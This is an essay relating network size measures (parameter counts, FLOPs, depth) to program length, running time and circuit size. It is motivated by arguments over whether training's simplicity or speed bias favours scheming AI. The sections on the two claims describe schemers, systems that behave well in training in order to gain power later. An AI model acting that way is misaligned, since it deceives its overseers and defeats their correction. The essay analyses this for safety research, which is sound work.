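# Which measures of a neural network's size stand for program length, running time and circuit size

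## Program length, running time and the claims about scheming

In writing on AI safety, scheming means that an AI system performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Older texts call it deceptive alignment. Whether ordinary training would produce such systems is an open question, and much of the argument is about which systems training favors when several would perform equally well. One claim is that training favors systems with a short specification, which makes schemers more likely, and another is that it favors systems that compute quickly, which makes them less likely. Both claims borrow from the theory of computer programs, where program length and running time have exact definitions. A neural network can be measured by its number of weights, its number of arithmetic operations, its depth or its size in bits, and a network that is large by one measure can be small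 by another. The meaning of the two claims therefore depends on which measure stands for program length and which for running time.

### Networks and their priors

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. The results are the input to the next layer. One run from the input through all the layers to the output is called a forward pass. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a forward pass gives a probability for each possible next token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts one further sequential pass for every token the model generates, so a long answer takes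 many passes.

The usual unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the computer's format for fractions. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) follows the common convention of counting a multiply-add as two operations, so the layer takes twelve FLOPs.

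Training sets a network's weights. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The examples almost never determine which function the network ends up computing. With seven binary inputs, for instance, there are 128 possible input combinations, and so 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38) that output a single bit. If a network has learned the right answers for 64 of the combinations, 2^64 functions still fit everything it has seen, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the rest. Real networks do better, so something besides the data must favour some functions over others. This is called the prior, or inductive bias, of training.

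In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) made the idea precise and tested it on these same functions. Their prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. They drew 10^8 sets of weights for a ten-layer network and found that the probability of a function drops roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. To measure complexity, they wrote the function's 128 outputs as a string of bits and applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods used in zip files. They then weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the weights from a wider distribution, and trained both kinds of network to zero error on 64 inputs. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias made clearly more mistakes on the other inputs. The prior, updated on the training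 data, also roughly predicted how often SGD arrived at each function.

This is good evidence for a simplicity bias in small networks on small problems, but weaker evidence about which kind of simplicity they favour. A Lempel-Ziv measure describes the function's list of outputs, not how many weights or steps the network used to produce them. Another result concerns width. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that, in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks could also compute take up disproportionately large regions of weight space, which is a bias towards small width. A bias in random weights also may not persist through training, a question that *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) studies separately.

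### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts, on some fixed universal computer (a computer that can imitate any other if it first receives a suitable program). A million alternating zeros and ones have a low K, since the program needs only the pattern and the count. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K close to a million, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. The chance that a random string has a program at least c bits shorter than itself is below 2^(-c). The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. It can be much smaller than K(x) if x and y have a lot in common.

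K is hard to apply to networks for two reasons. No algorithm can compute it for every string, so experiments have to use stand-ins such as Lempel-Ziv. It also depends on the chosen computer. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) restate the standard result that changing the computer shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This constant matters little for very long strings, but for one particular finite object it may be larger than the difference at issue. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that one could choose a programming language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical account of the theory, adds that any predictor one can actually run, including a neural network, must correspond to some computable description length with restrictive assumptions of its own.

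In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used program length to define a prior. If a universal computer is given random coin flips as its program, the prior probability of x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(-L), so the prior of x is the sum of 2^(-L) over all programs whose output begins with x, and each additional bit halves a program's weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so two programs of the same length count equally even if one finishes at once and the other runs for billions of years. In the strict sense, a simplicity prior is a weighting of this kind.

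### Programs that also pay for time

Jürgen Schmidhuber thought this indifference to time a defect. The Solomonoff prior, Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, complained, gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His remedy builds on a measure due to Leonid Levin, who had added a charge for time to the program's length. Levin's complexity Kt(x) is the smallest value of

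L + log T

over all programs that print x, where L is the program's length in bits, T is the number of steps it takes and the logarithm is to base 2. Doubling the running time thus costs exactly as much as one more bit of program.

Schmidhuber had already set out the construction of the speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). It starts from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of length L up to i gets 2^(i-L) steps, so short programs get more time than long ones, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. A program that needs T steps to complete its output does so in the first phase whose number is at least L + log₂ T. Schmidhuber then required the total probability of everything that takes longer than t to compute to be inversely proportional to t. To get this, he gave each phase half the weight of the previous one and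 weighted programs within a phase by 2^(-L), as Solomonoff had.

Length therefore enters twice, once through the phase and once through the weight within it. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, worked out the consequence. Up to a constant factor, a program's contribution to Schmidhuber's prior is

2^(-2L) / T.

They also proposed a simpler variant, 2^(-L) / T, whose negative base-2 logarithm is exactly Levin's L + log T. In Schmidhuber's version, each additional bit of program length divides the weight by four, and doubling the running time divides it by two. So the original speed prior is a simplicity prior with an added penalty that grows only with the logarithm of running time.

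The name "speed prior" is still fair because only the fast programs matter in the limit. Schmidhuber was interested in infinite strings. As a program's output grows, its length stays fixed but its running time keeps rising. If one program becomes slower than another by an ever larger factor, its share of the total weight shrinks to zero. Filan and colleagues proved the same for their variant. For a single finite task, though, length usually affects a program's weight more than running time does.

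A small example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that a function takes a 20-bit input and returns one bit, and that there are two programs for it. The first is a loop, 200 bits long, which goes round a million times before it answers. The second is a table of all 2^20 answers with a 200-bit routine for finding the right entry, and it needs 20 steps. (The step count assumes that the table is already in memory and that the computer can go straight to any entry.)

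| | Loop | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bits | 200 | about 1,049,000 |
| Steps for one input | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Length plus log of steps | about 220 | about 1,049,000 |

The loop is far shorter than the table but takes 50,000 times as many steps. Levin's mixed measure still favors the loop, because a million steps add only 20 bits. Under a logarithmic time penalty, the table would score better only if each doubling of the running time added more than about 67,000 bits. If the penalty is instead proportional to the number of steps, a little over one bit per step is enough to reverse the order.

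### "The speed prior" in alignment writing

Writers on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, use the name "speed prior" more loosely. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) applies it to a class of weightings. Some combine a program's length with its running time, which may be the maximum over all inputs or the average over some of them. Others combine the size and depth of a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logic gates. Hubinger explains that the weightings for programs must include length because running time alone does not yield a probability distribution. Infinitely many programs differ only in instructions that they never carry out. These programs are equally fast, so running time alone would give them equal weights, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to one.

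He also says that a strong enough penalty on running time would favour tables that memorise the training data, and programs that write out a loop as a fixed number of repetitions and fail when the task needs one more. He gives the example of spheres bouncing around in a box. If most collisions in the training data happen between close neighbours, a preference for short programs leads to one general rule for any pair of spheres, while a preference for speed leads to a faster program that checks only the neighbours and fails once the spheres mix. He concedes that training data with plenty of mixing would remove the problem. One comment on the post points out that a table is not always the fastest option, since a function that returns the last bit of its input is faster to compute directly than to look up.

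Another reader objected to moving between programs and circuits at all. The reader argued that intuitions about priors over programs are a poor guide to large randomly initialised networks, that it is odd to treat circuit size as a measure of speed, and that the most important prior is a function's probability under the network's initial distribution of weights, which is the P(f) that Mingard and colleagues estimated. The objection seems right at least in that no one can justifiably apply a conclusion about programs to networks without saying which measure of the network's size stands for which property of the program.

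### The two claims

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the fullest statement of the arguments about scheming. Carlsmith uses "schemer" for a system that understands the process training it and seeks high reward in training specifically to get power for itself or other AIs later. Systems that flatter their users or want reward for its own sake are not schemers, even if they are deceptive. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are trained with standard methods and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

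The simplicity claim rests on the wide range of goals that could lead a system to scheme. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to behave well in training, if good behaviour helps it to pursue the goal afterwards, and some of these goals may need very few bits to specify. A system that behaves well for other reasons needs a goal from a much narrower range, which puts it at a disadvantage if training favours short specifications.

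The speed claim, by contrast, is that a penalty on computation favours a system that aims only to do the task over a schemer. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether to stop behaving well, while the other system can skip both steps.

Neither claim yet specifies a measure. Carlsmith distinguishes two things "simple" could mean: the length of the code if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, and the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. The code length is related to Kolmogorov complexity, but it takes further argument to turn the parameter count into a program length. "Speed" is also ambiguous, since the extra reasoning might add to the total work, the number of sequential steps or both. Carlsmith points out that this reasoning may also need its own machinery in the weights, which would add to the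 program's length.

How steeply the prior penalizes running time matters just as much. If scheming made a system twice as slow, which would be a large slowdown in practice, Schmidhuber's prior would only halve its weight. A goal one bit shorter would multiply the weight by four, more than making up the loss. A preference for speed could therefore keep schemers out only if it penalized computation far more steeply than the original speed prior does.

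## What circuit size counts, and how it relates to program length and running time

A prior on circuit size penalizes computation far more steeply than the original speed prior does. Doubling the work roughly doubles the penalty, whereas the speed prior uses the logarithm of running time and so adds only one bit. A prior on circuit size also penalizes description length, because a circuit is a list of gates and a longer list takes more bits to write. Whether it is a speed prior, a simplicity prior or a mixture therefore depends on how circuits convert into programs and back.

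### Gates and wires

A Boolean circuit computes a function on a fixed number of input bits. Its AND and OR gates take two bits each, and its NOT gates take one. A gate's output can feed any number of later gates but never an earlier one. Conventions for measuring size vary. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, 2026) counts only the two-input gates, while *Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2005) counts the connections between gates. The two counts usually differ by a factor of about two.

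A circuit has no loops. A program can apply one instruction to a million pieces of data, but a circuit needs a separate copy of the gates for each piece. A circuit also can't stop early on an easy input, because every gate runs on every input. The number of gates is therefore both the number of parts to specify and the number of elementary operations in each run. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a task defined for all lengths needs a separate circuit for each.

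### From a circuit to a program

To write a circuit down, one numbers the inputs and the gates, then lists each gate's type and the numbers of the two places it reads from. With s gates and n inputs, each of those numbers takes about log₂(s + n) bits. A circuit with 1,000 gates and 100 inputs comes to about 22 bits per gate, or 22,000 bits in all. Part of this is waste, because any other numbering of the gates would describe the same circuit. Beame (2008), in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*, allows for the waste and shows that circuits with S gates compute at most

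(12eS)^(S+1)

different functions, where e is about 2.718. Singling out one of these functions takes the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits, which is about 15,000 bits for 1,000 gates and grows like S log S.

A program can store the list of gates in a circuit of size s and evaluate them one after another. The program's length is that of the list plus a fixed routine for reading it. It takes about s steps on a computer that can access any entry directly, and about s² log s on the slower machine that Allender and colleagues analyse. So a small circuit always gives a short, fast program.

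### From a program to a circuit

In the other direction, unrolling a program turns it into a circuit. The standard construction starts from a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves one cell at a time along a tape. If the machine runs for T steps, the contents of the tape after each step form the rows of a grid about T cells wide and T cells high. Each cell depends only on a few neighbouring cells in the row above, so a small, fixed number of gates can compute it, and the whole circuit has about T² gates.

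Most of these gates only copy, since the machine changes only the cell under its head. The circuit can't simply omit them, because its wiring is fixed and the head's position may depend on the input. Beame sketches a way around this. Hennie and Stearns had found that a two-tape machine can imitate the original in about T log T steps, with head positions that depend only on the step number. The circuit then needs gates only at those positions, a constant number for each step. Pippenger and Fischer (1979), in *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, used similar methods to turn T steps into a circuit with about T log T gates and a depth proportional to T.

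Program length does not appear in this result only because a Turing machine can reach no more than about T cells in T steps. On a computer that can go straight to any memory address, a program can answer in 20 steps from a table with a million entries, reading a different entry for each input, but the equivalent circuit has to account for every entry. For such computers, a small circuit is guaranteed only if the program is short as well as fast.

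A short program that runs for a very long time may need a huge circuit, as a counting argument shows. There are 2^(2^20) functions that take 20 bits and return one. By Beame's bound, circuits with up to 50,000 gates compute fewer than one in 2^16,000 of them. A program can go through the truth tables of all these functions in order (a truth table lists a function's output for every input), try every circuit with up to 50,000 gates on each table, and stop at the first table that none of them computes. Given an input, it then returns the matching entry in that table. A few thousand bits should be enough for this program, yet the function it computes needs more than 50,000 gates. With 100 input bits and a correspondingly higher limit, the program would hardly grow, but the circuit would need about 10^28 gates. The program would take too long to finish on any physical computer.

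### A measure that adds time to length

If circuit size depends on length and time together, a measure of programs that adds the two should track it. Allender and colleagues define one. They first change what it means for a program to describe a string x. Instead of printing x, the program receives a position i and has to identify the bit at that position. If x is a function's truth table, then i is an input to the function, and the running time is the time for a single evaluation. This changes Levin's Kt by a logarithmic term at most. Their new measure is

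KT(x) = the smallest value of L + t,

where L is the program's length in bits and t is its running time per bit of x. Kt differs only in charging log t instead of t.

KT and circuit size are provably polynomially related. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the smallest circuit for a function has at most KT⁴ gates, and KT is at most the square of the circuit size. The proof converts a program into a circuit by unrolling the program and wiring in its description, and converts a circuit into a program by using the gate list as the program's data.

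A reader pointed out a problem with the theorem. The string of n zeros has a circuit of constant size, because its function always returns zero, but any description of the string must also encode n, which often takes about log n bits. Allender and van Melkebeek reply in *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size* that circuit size should include the input gates, and that the theorem holds under that definition.

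The same paper also relates circuit size to the older measures, and its results show that K, Kt and KT differ in how much computation they leave uncounted. KT agrees with Kt up to a constant factor if programs can consult an outside source that solves, in one step, any instance of a certain problem that otherwise takes exponential time. If the source instead determines whether any given program halts, KT agrees with K up to a constant factor and a logarithmic term.

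The polynomial relation between KT and circuit size is loose, however. A function with a moderate KT doesn't need an astronomically large circuit, but if two functions' KT values differ by a factor of two, we can't tell from the relation which has the smaller circuit. An argument about two rival AI systems would need a comparison about that precise. KT also depends more heavily on the chosen computer. Changing the computer adds only a small term to K or Kt, but it can multiply KT. This matters a great deal in a prior that weights a function by 2^(-size), because doubling every size squares every weight, so odds of a thousand to one become a million to one. The choice between counting gates and counting wires has the same effect.

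### A loop and a table in numbers

Suppose a circuit with 1,000 gates turns a 100-bit state into a new 100-bit state, and a program applies it 1,000 times and returns one bit of the result. The gate list takes up about 22,000 bits of the program, and perhaps 1,000 more specify which gates hold the new state and run the loop. At one step per gate, the program takes a million steps. Because the wiring is the same in every round, the unrolled circuit is 1,000 copies in a row, with no logarithmic factor in its size. If each copy is 10 gates deep, the unrolled circuit is 10,000 gates deep.

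For comparison, a circuit can read a lookup table on 20 input bits whose entries follow no pattern by using a tree of selectors, each of which uses one input bit to choose between two values. A selector takes three gates, not counting the shared NOT gates, and is two gates deep, so 20 levels give a depth of about 40. The full tree has about three million gates. But there are only 65,536 different functions of the last four input bits, so the circuit can compute each of these once and share the results, using fewer than 400,000 gates in total. By Beame's counting bound, almost all such tables need more than 50,000 gates.

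| | Loop, 1,000 rounds | Loop, 2,000 rounds | Table, 20 input bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length in bits | 23,000 | 23,000 | 1,049,000 |
| Steps for one input | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 20 |
| Length plus log of steps (Kt) | 23,020 | 23,021 | 1,049,000 |
| Length plus steps (KT) | 1,023,000 | 2,023,000 | 1,049,000 |
| Gates | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 50,000 to 400,000 |
| Depth | 10,000 | 20,000 | about 40 |

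Doubling the number of rounds adds one bit to Kt and a million gates to the circuit. The table's Kt is about 45 times that of the shorter loop, their KT values are almost equal, and the loop needs more gates than the table.

These are different functions, so a prior would not have to rank one above the other. It would have to in the earlier example, where the table computes the same function as a 200-bit loop that runs a million times on a 20-bit input. Levin's measure favoured the loop. Unrolled, that loop has at least a million gates, while the table needs fewer than 400,000, so a preference for small circuits favours the table unless some third circuit is smaller than both. Tables lose this advantage on long inputs, because each additional input bit doubles the number of entries.

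### Whether circuit size gives a probability distribution

Hubinger argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that circuit size includes a simplicity prior, because the number of gates is a type of description length. This is correct up to a logarithmic factor if the description is a list of the gates. But a gate list has no loops or subroutines, so it can be much longer than a program that generates the same circuit. The million-gate circuit above takes about 41 million bits as a gate list, while the program that generates it takes 23,000 bits. A function can have low Kolmogorov complexity and still need a very large circuit.

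He also claims that circuit size yields a proper probability distribution by itself, which the running time of a Turing machine does not. Instructions that never run add nothing to running time, but circuit size includes idle gates, so there are only finitely many circuits of each size for a given number of inputs.

The obvious prior, which gives each circuit with s gates a weight of 2^(-s), can't be rescaled to sum to one, even though there are only finitely many circuits of each size. Each gate can read from any earlier gate, so the number of circuits grows roughly like 2^(s log s), even if all numberings of the same circuit count as one. There are more than 2^8,500 circuits with 1,000 gates, so their weights alone add up to more than 2^7,500, and larger circuits contribute still more. Dividing the weight by three or a hundred for each gate, instead of two, doesn't fix this, because the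 number of circuits still outgrows the shrinking weights at larger sizes.

Weighting each circuit by 2^(-b) does work, where b is the number of bits in its gate list. As long as no complete list is also the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most one, because 2^(-b) is the probability of producing the list by flipping a fair coin for each bit, as in Solomonoff's prior. Each gate then takes about 22 bits in a circuit of 1,000 gates and 41 bits in a circuit of a million. Hubinger's claim therefore needs a correction, but his explanation of it still holds: circuit size gives a distribution because, and only to the extent that, it works as a description length.

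Giving weights to functions instead of circuits would make the sum in the original claim finite, but it would remove the contrast with Turing machines. There are finitely many functions on 20 input bits, so any positive weighting of them has a finite sum, whether it uses running time or 2^(-s), where s is the size of the function's smallest circuit. The 2^(-s) prior would also be useless, because nearly all the probability would go to functions that are close to patternless tables. Every function on 20 bits has a circuit with fewer than 400,000 gates, so the total weight exceeds 2^648,000. Fewer than 2^598,000 functions need at most 30,000 gates, so even if each had weight 1, their combined probability would be below 2^(-50,000).

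Hubinger counts it in favour of circuit size that there is no balance between speed and simplicity to tune. Normalisation fixes only the mildest penalty allowed, however. A prior that charged ten times as many bits per gate would also give a finite sum, and it would favour small circuits far more strongly. He himself says that it is unclear why the balance that circuit size happens to strike should be the right one for safety. (Whether the smallest circuit for a task could itself be a schemer is a further question.)

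### Size, depth and the word "speed"

A penalty on gates is partly a penalty on description length, so it seems odd to treat circuit size as a measure of speed and contrast it with a simplicity prior. Circuit size does equal running time if a single processor evaluates the gates one at a time, but if all the gates work in parallel, the running time is the circuit's depth. A trained network can also be written as a circuit, with many gates for each multiplication, so the same ambiguity applies to networks.

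One circuit can be shallower than another but much larger. Unrolled, the 100-bit loop needs a million gates and has a depth of 10,000. A lookup table for it would have 2^100 entries, which a tree of selectors could read at a depth of about 200, but with more than 10^30 gates. A strong preference for shallow circuits would therefore favor the table, while a preference for small ones would favor the loop, which is smaller by a factor of more than 10^24.

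One commenter pointed out that a table is not always the fastest option when speed is measured by depth. A table's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, and some functions need less depth than that. A reply in the thread said that realistic tasks need more, which is plausible but unproven.

The same commenter doubted that logarithmic depth accurately measures physical running time. Signals take time to travel, and the volume they can reach grows only with the cube of the time, so looking something up among N entries should take time proportional to the cube root of N. If the circuit also has to shed heat through its surface, the square root is a better estimate. A lookup among the 2^100 entries above would then take about 10^10 or 10^15 units of time instead of 200. By either estimate, the loop is much faster than the table. The commenter proposed a prior based on such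 physical running times, which would penalise giant tables even if it depended only on speed.

### Measured sizes are upper bounds

All these definitions refer to the smallest program or circuit for a function, but an experimenter has only a particular one, whose size is an upper bound on the minimum. The minimum can be much smaller, even in simple cases. If the 1,000-gate step of the loop just adds a fixed number to the state, then 1,000 rounds add 1,000 times that number. A single adder of about 1,000 gates can do that, so the million-gate circuit is about 1,000 times larger than necessary.

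For program length, the gap can't be closed in general, because no algorithm computes K. A smallest circuit can in principle be found by trying all circuits in order of size and checking each against the function's truth table. But there are more than 2^300 circuits with only 50 gates on 20 inputs, and nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case.

Theorists study this as the minimum circuit size problem: given a truth table and a number s, decide whether some circuit of at most s gates computes the function. An efficient algorithm for it would break every one-way function, the basic ingredient of cryptography, so most researchers expect that none exists. Nobody has yet settled whether the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Jackman notes that a proof of NP-completeness would also show that two major complexity classes,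 EXP and ZPP, are different, which helps explain why one is so hard to find. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) lists variants that have been proved hard, including those for functions with several outputs and for partial functions, whose truth tables have gaps. In 2025 Hirahara and Ilango derived the NP-hardness of an approximate version from several strong assumptions. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, needed only two assumptions, one from cryptography and one about the length of logical proofs, but their result is for a version that replaces the truth table with a circuit that generates labelled examples. The original proof for partial functions relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed in October 2026 to have disproved with an AI model. According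 to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the hypothesis's two originators are helping to organise an independent review. A later proof for partial functions does not use the hypothesis, so that result would hold even if the hypothesis is false.

Partial functions are the case closest to machine learning, because training data also specify outputs for only some inputs. If NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, even randomised ones, then no efficient training method can always find the smallest circuit that fits the data. Training may still favour small circuits and may often find one close to the smallest.

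Proofs that a particular function needs a large circuit are even rarer. Almost every function on n bits needs about 2^n/n gates, but for concrete problems such as checking a list for duplicates, the proven minimum has only grown in proportion to the input's length. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two researchers noticed a slightly higher bound for that problem in a long preprint from OpenAI. The new bound is higher by a power of log n, and independent specialists have not yet confirmed it.

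## Parameter count and the number of operations in a forward pass

A trained network is one circuit for the function it computes, though rarely the smallest. Finding the size of that circuit requires converting weights and arithmetic operations into gates. This is easy if the network uses each weight exactly once per input, but language models reuse weights across tokens, and many leave most of their weights unused on any one token.

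### From weights to gates

In a plain feedforward network, the number of parameters, the number of operations in a forward pass and the number of gates in the equivalent arithmetic circuit differ only by small constant factors. Each weight accounts for two FLOPs per input, a multiplication and an addition, so a network with a million weights performs two million. The equivalent circuit, in which each gate adds or multiplies two numbers, has two million gates and a million constants that hold the weights.

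Building the arithmetic from logic gates adds a larger constant factor. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by long multiplication takes 64 AND gates, one for each pair of bits, and about 56 one-bit adders of five gates each. That is roughly 350 gates, and adding the product to a running total brings the count to about 500. Some weights need far fewer, since multiplying by zero or one takes no gates.

For networks of this type, penalizing the number of parameters also penalizes the number of operations and the circuit size, so an argument about one of these measures applies to the others with little error.

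### Weights that work many times

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small grid of weights at every position. A three-by-three grid has only nine weights, but applying it to an image of a million pixels takes about nine million multiplications.

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, reuse their weights across tokens. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) follows the usual convention that a forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. A forward pass of a billion-parameter model over a thousand tokens therefore takes about two trillion FLOPs.

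Transformers also perform operations that involve no weights. In attention, the network compares each token with earlier ones and mixes in information from them, so both factors in each multiplication come from the text. A standard layer of width d (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token) has 12d² weights, which require 24d² FLOPs per token. Attending to T tokens requires about 4dT more. The two amounts are equal at T = 6d, which is about 24,000 tokens for a layer of width 4,000. With more tokens than that, most of the running time goes to operations that the parameter count doesn't reflect.

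A looped transformer goes further. It stores one block of layers and runs the block several times in a row, each time on the output of the previous pass. Schwethelm and colleagues put its cost per token at

2 × (N_once + r × N_rec) FLOPs,

where N_once is the number of weights outside the loop, N_rec the number inside it and r the number of passes. Attention comes on top of this. Doubling r nearly doubles the operations if most weights are in the loop, and adds no parameters.

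### Weights that mostly stay idle

Other designs store far more parameters than they use for each input. A language model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 and a width of 2,000, the table has 100 million parameters, but looking up a token reads only 2,000 of them and involves no multiplication. Papers differ in how they count such tables. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), for example, leaves embeddings out of its count of active parameters. It also applies the factor of 6 to what it describes as a forward pass, although that factor normally includes the extra work of training. Published FLOP counts can therefore differ by a factor of three because of counting conventions alone.

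Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are designed to leave most of their weights unused for each token. In each MoE layer, a set of blocks called experts replaces the single block that would otherwise process every token. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a model with 128 experts, of which 4 run per token. The model has 119 billion parameters and uses 6 billion of them for each token.

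In mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, the rule of 2 FLOPs per parameter applies only to the active parameters. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, compared the training version of the rule with a module-by-module estimate and found the two close at every level of sparsity (the share of experts that are idle). They also suggest thinking of weight sharing as negative sparsity, since a looped model uses the same parameters more than once, while an MoE model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

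### The larger of the two counts

Let N be the number of stored weights and U the number of times the network uses a weight to process an input, counting repeats. A program that runs the network stores each weight once, together with a short routine, so its length is about N times the number of bits per weight. The program performs about 2U FLOPs, plus those for attention.

In a circuit, every use of a weight needs a multiplier and an adder of its own, which makes 2U arithmetic gates. The circuit must also contain all N weights as constants, because some other input may call for the ones that this input leaves idle. The total is about

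N + 2U,

which is never more than twice the larger term. Circuit size therefore follows the total parameters or the unrolled operations, whichever is greater. Parameter count alone is closer to description length, and operation count alone to total running time. The looped transformer corresponds to the million-step loop in the earlier example, and the embedding table and the idle experts correspond to the lookup table.

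A forward pass of Mistral Large 3 takes fewer operations than the model has parameters when the input is very short, and more when it is longer. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) lists 675 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active, so each token takes about 82 billion FLOPs. The parameter count is about eight times the number of operations for one token, but nine tokens take more operations than the model has parameters. The model's documentation page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), lists a context of 256,000 tokens. At that length, the weights alone account for about 2 × 10^16 FLOPs, some 31,000 times the number of parameters.

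The table compares the two Mistral models with Ouro, a looped model that passes each token through the same layers four times (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*).

| | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral Small 4 | Ouro 1.4B, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 675 billion | 119 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Weight uses per token | 41 billion | 6 billion | about 5.6 billion |
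| FLOPs per token, without attention | 82 billion | 12 billion | about 11 billion |
| FLOPs exceed total parameters from | the 9th token | the 10th token | the 1st token |

Mistral Small 4 and Ouro perform almost the same number of operations per token, but Mistral Small 4 stores 85 times as many weights. A prior on running time would therefore hardly distinguish them, while a prior on description length would separate them by hundreds of billions of bits.

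The crossing points assume that holding a constant takes as much circuitry as an addition or a multiplication. In logic gates, holding a constant takes much less, but the circuit also needs gates to fetch the right experts' weights. For Mistral Small 4 with 8-bit weights, a simple circuit needs about half a gate per stored bit to fetch one expert. Fetching four therefore takes about two gates per stored bit, or 2 trillion gates per token, compared with about 3 trillion for the arithmetic. Even if the circuit fetches the weights again for each token, its size stays within a factor of two of the size needed for the operations alone, from the first token on. In a model that used a much smaller share of its weights, fetching would take more gates than the arithmetic, and this simple circuit would be larger than an estimate based on either the parameter count or the operation count.

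Operation counts can also vary between inputs. Ouro has a gate that can end the loop early on easy tokens. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Ouro with specially trained gates scored 66% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using an average of 2.5 passes, compared with about 67% using all four. Stopping early reduces the program's average running time, but the circuit still has to contain all four passes for every token.

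### More parameters for the same work

Mixture-of-experts models let researchers vary the number of parameters while holding operations fixed, either for each token or for the whole of training. Abnar and colleagues fixed the total for training, at budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOPs, and trained models in which between 0 and 98% of the experts were inactive. At each budget, sparser models had lower loss, the standard measure of error in predicting text. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters.

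This result doesn't isolate the value of stored weights, because a model with half as many active parameters can train on twice as many tokens with the same compute. When Abnar and colleagues held the total number of parameters fixed as well, sparsity helped only up to a point, and models of up to about 500 million parameters usually did best with no sparsity.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, extended the comparison to models with up to 79 billion parameters and again found no best level of sparsity. At any fixed number of FLOPs, their fitted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the edge of the tested range, where more than 98% of the parameters were idle. A best level appeared only when they also accounted for the memory and communication that idle weights require on a real cluster. They cite earlier work in which adding experts, with the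 computation per token held fixed, also lowered the loss but took up more memory, which a FLOP budget does not include.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the effect of stored weights in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Their models all had 16 layers and were trained on the same 125 billion tokens. Each layer had 8 to 256 experts, with 2 to 16 active per token, so the researchers could add experts without changing the data or the computation per token. As the total number of parameters grew, training loss fell steadily, as did errors on trivia questions and on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings. But on two sets of school mathematics problems, performance improved at first and then got worse. Models with more active parameters reached a higher peak on these problems before declining.

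Part of the decline may come from a shortage of data. When the number of training tokens is fixed, each added expert leaves fewer tokens per parameter, and Nakamura and colleagues found that reasoning peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter. But a shortage of data can't explain the whole decline, because among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning after the main training nor more computation at test time removed the pattern.

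Abnar and colleagues also found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with equal pretraining loss. Writing out intermediate steps helped their sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters, which suggests that some of the computation missing from the forward pass can be done by writing a longer answer. They also summarise an earlier study, *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), in which adding experts kept improving memorisation, but reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total number of parameters.

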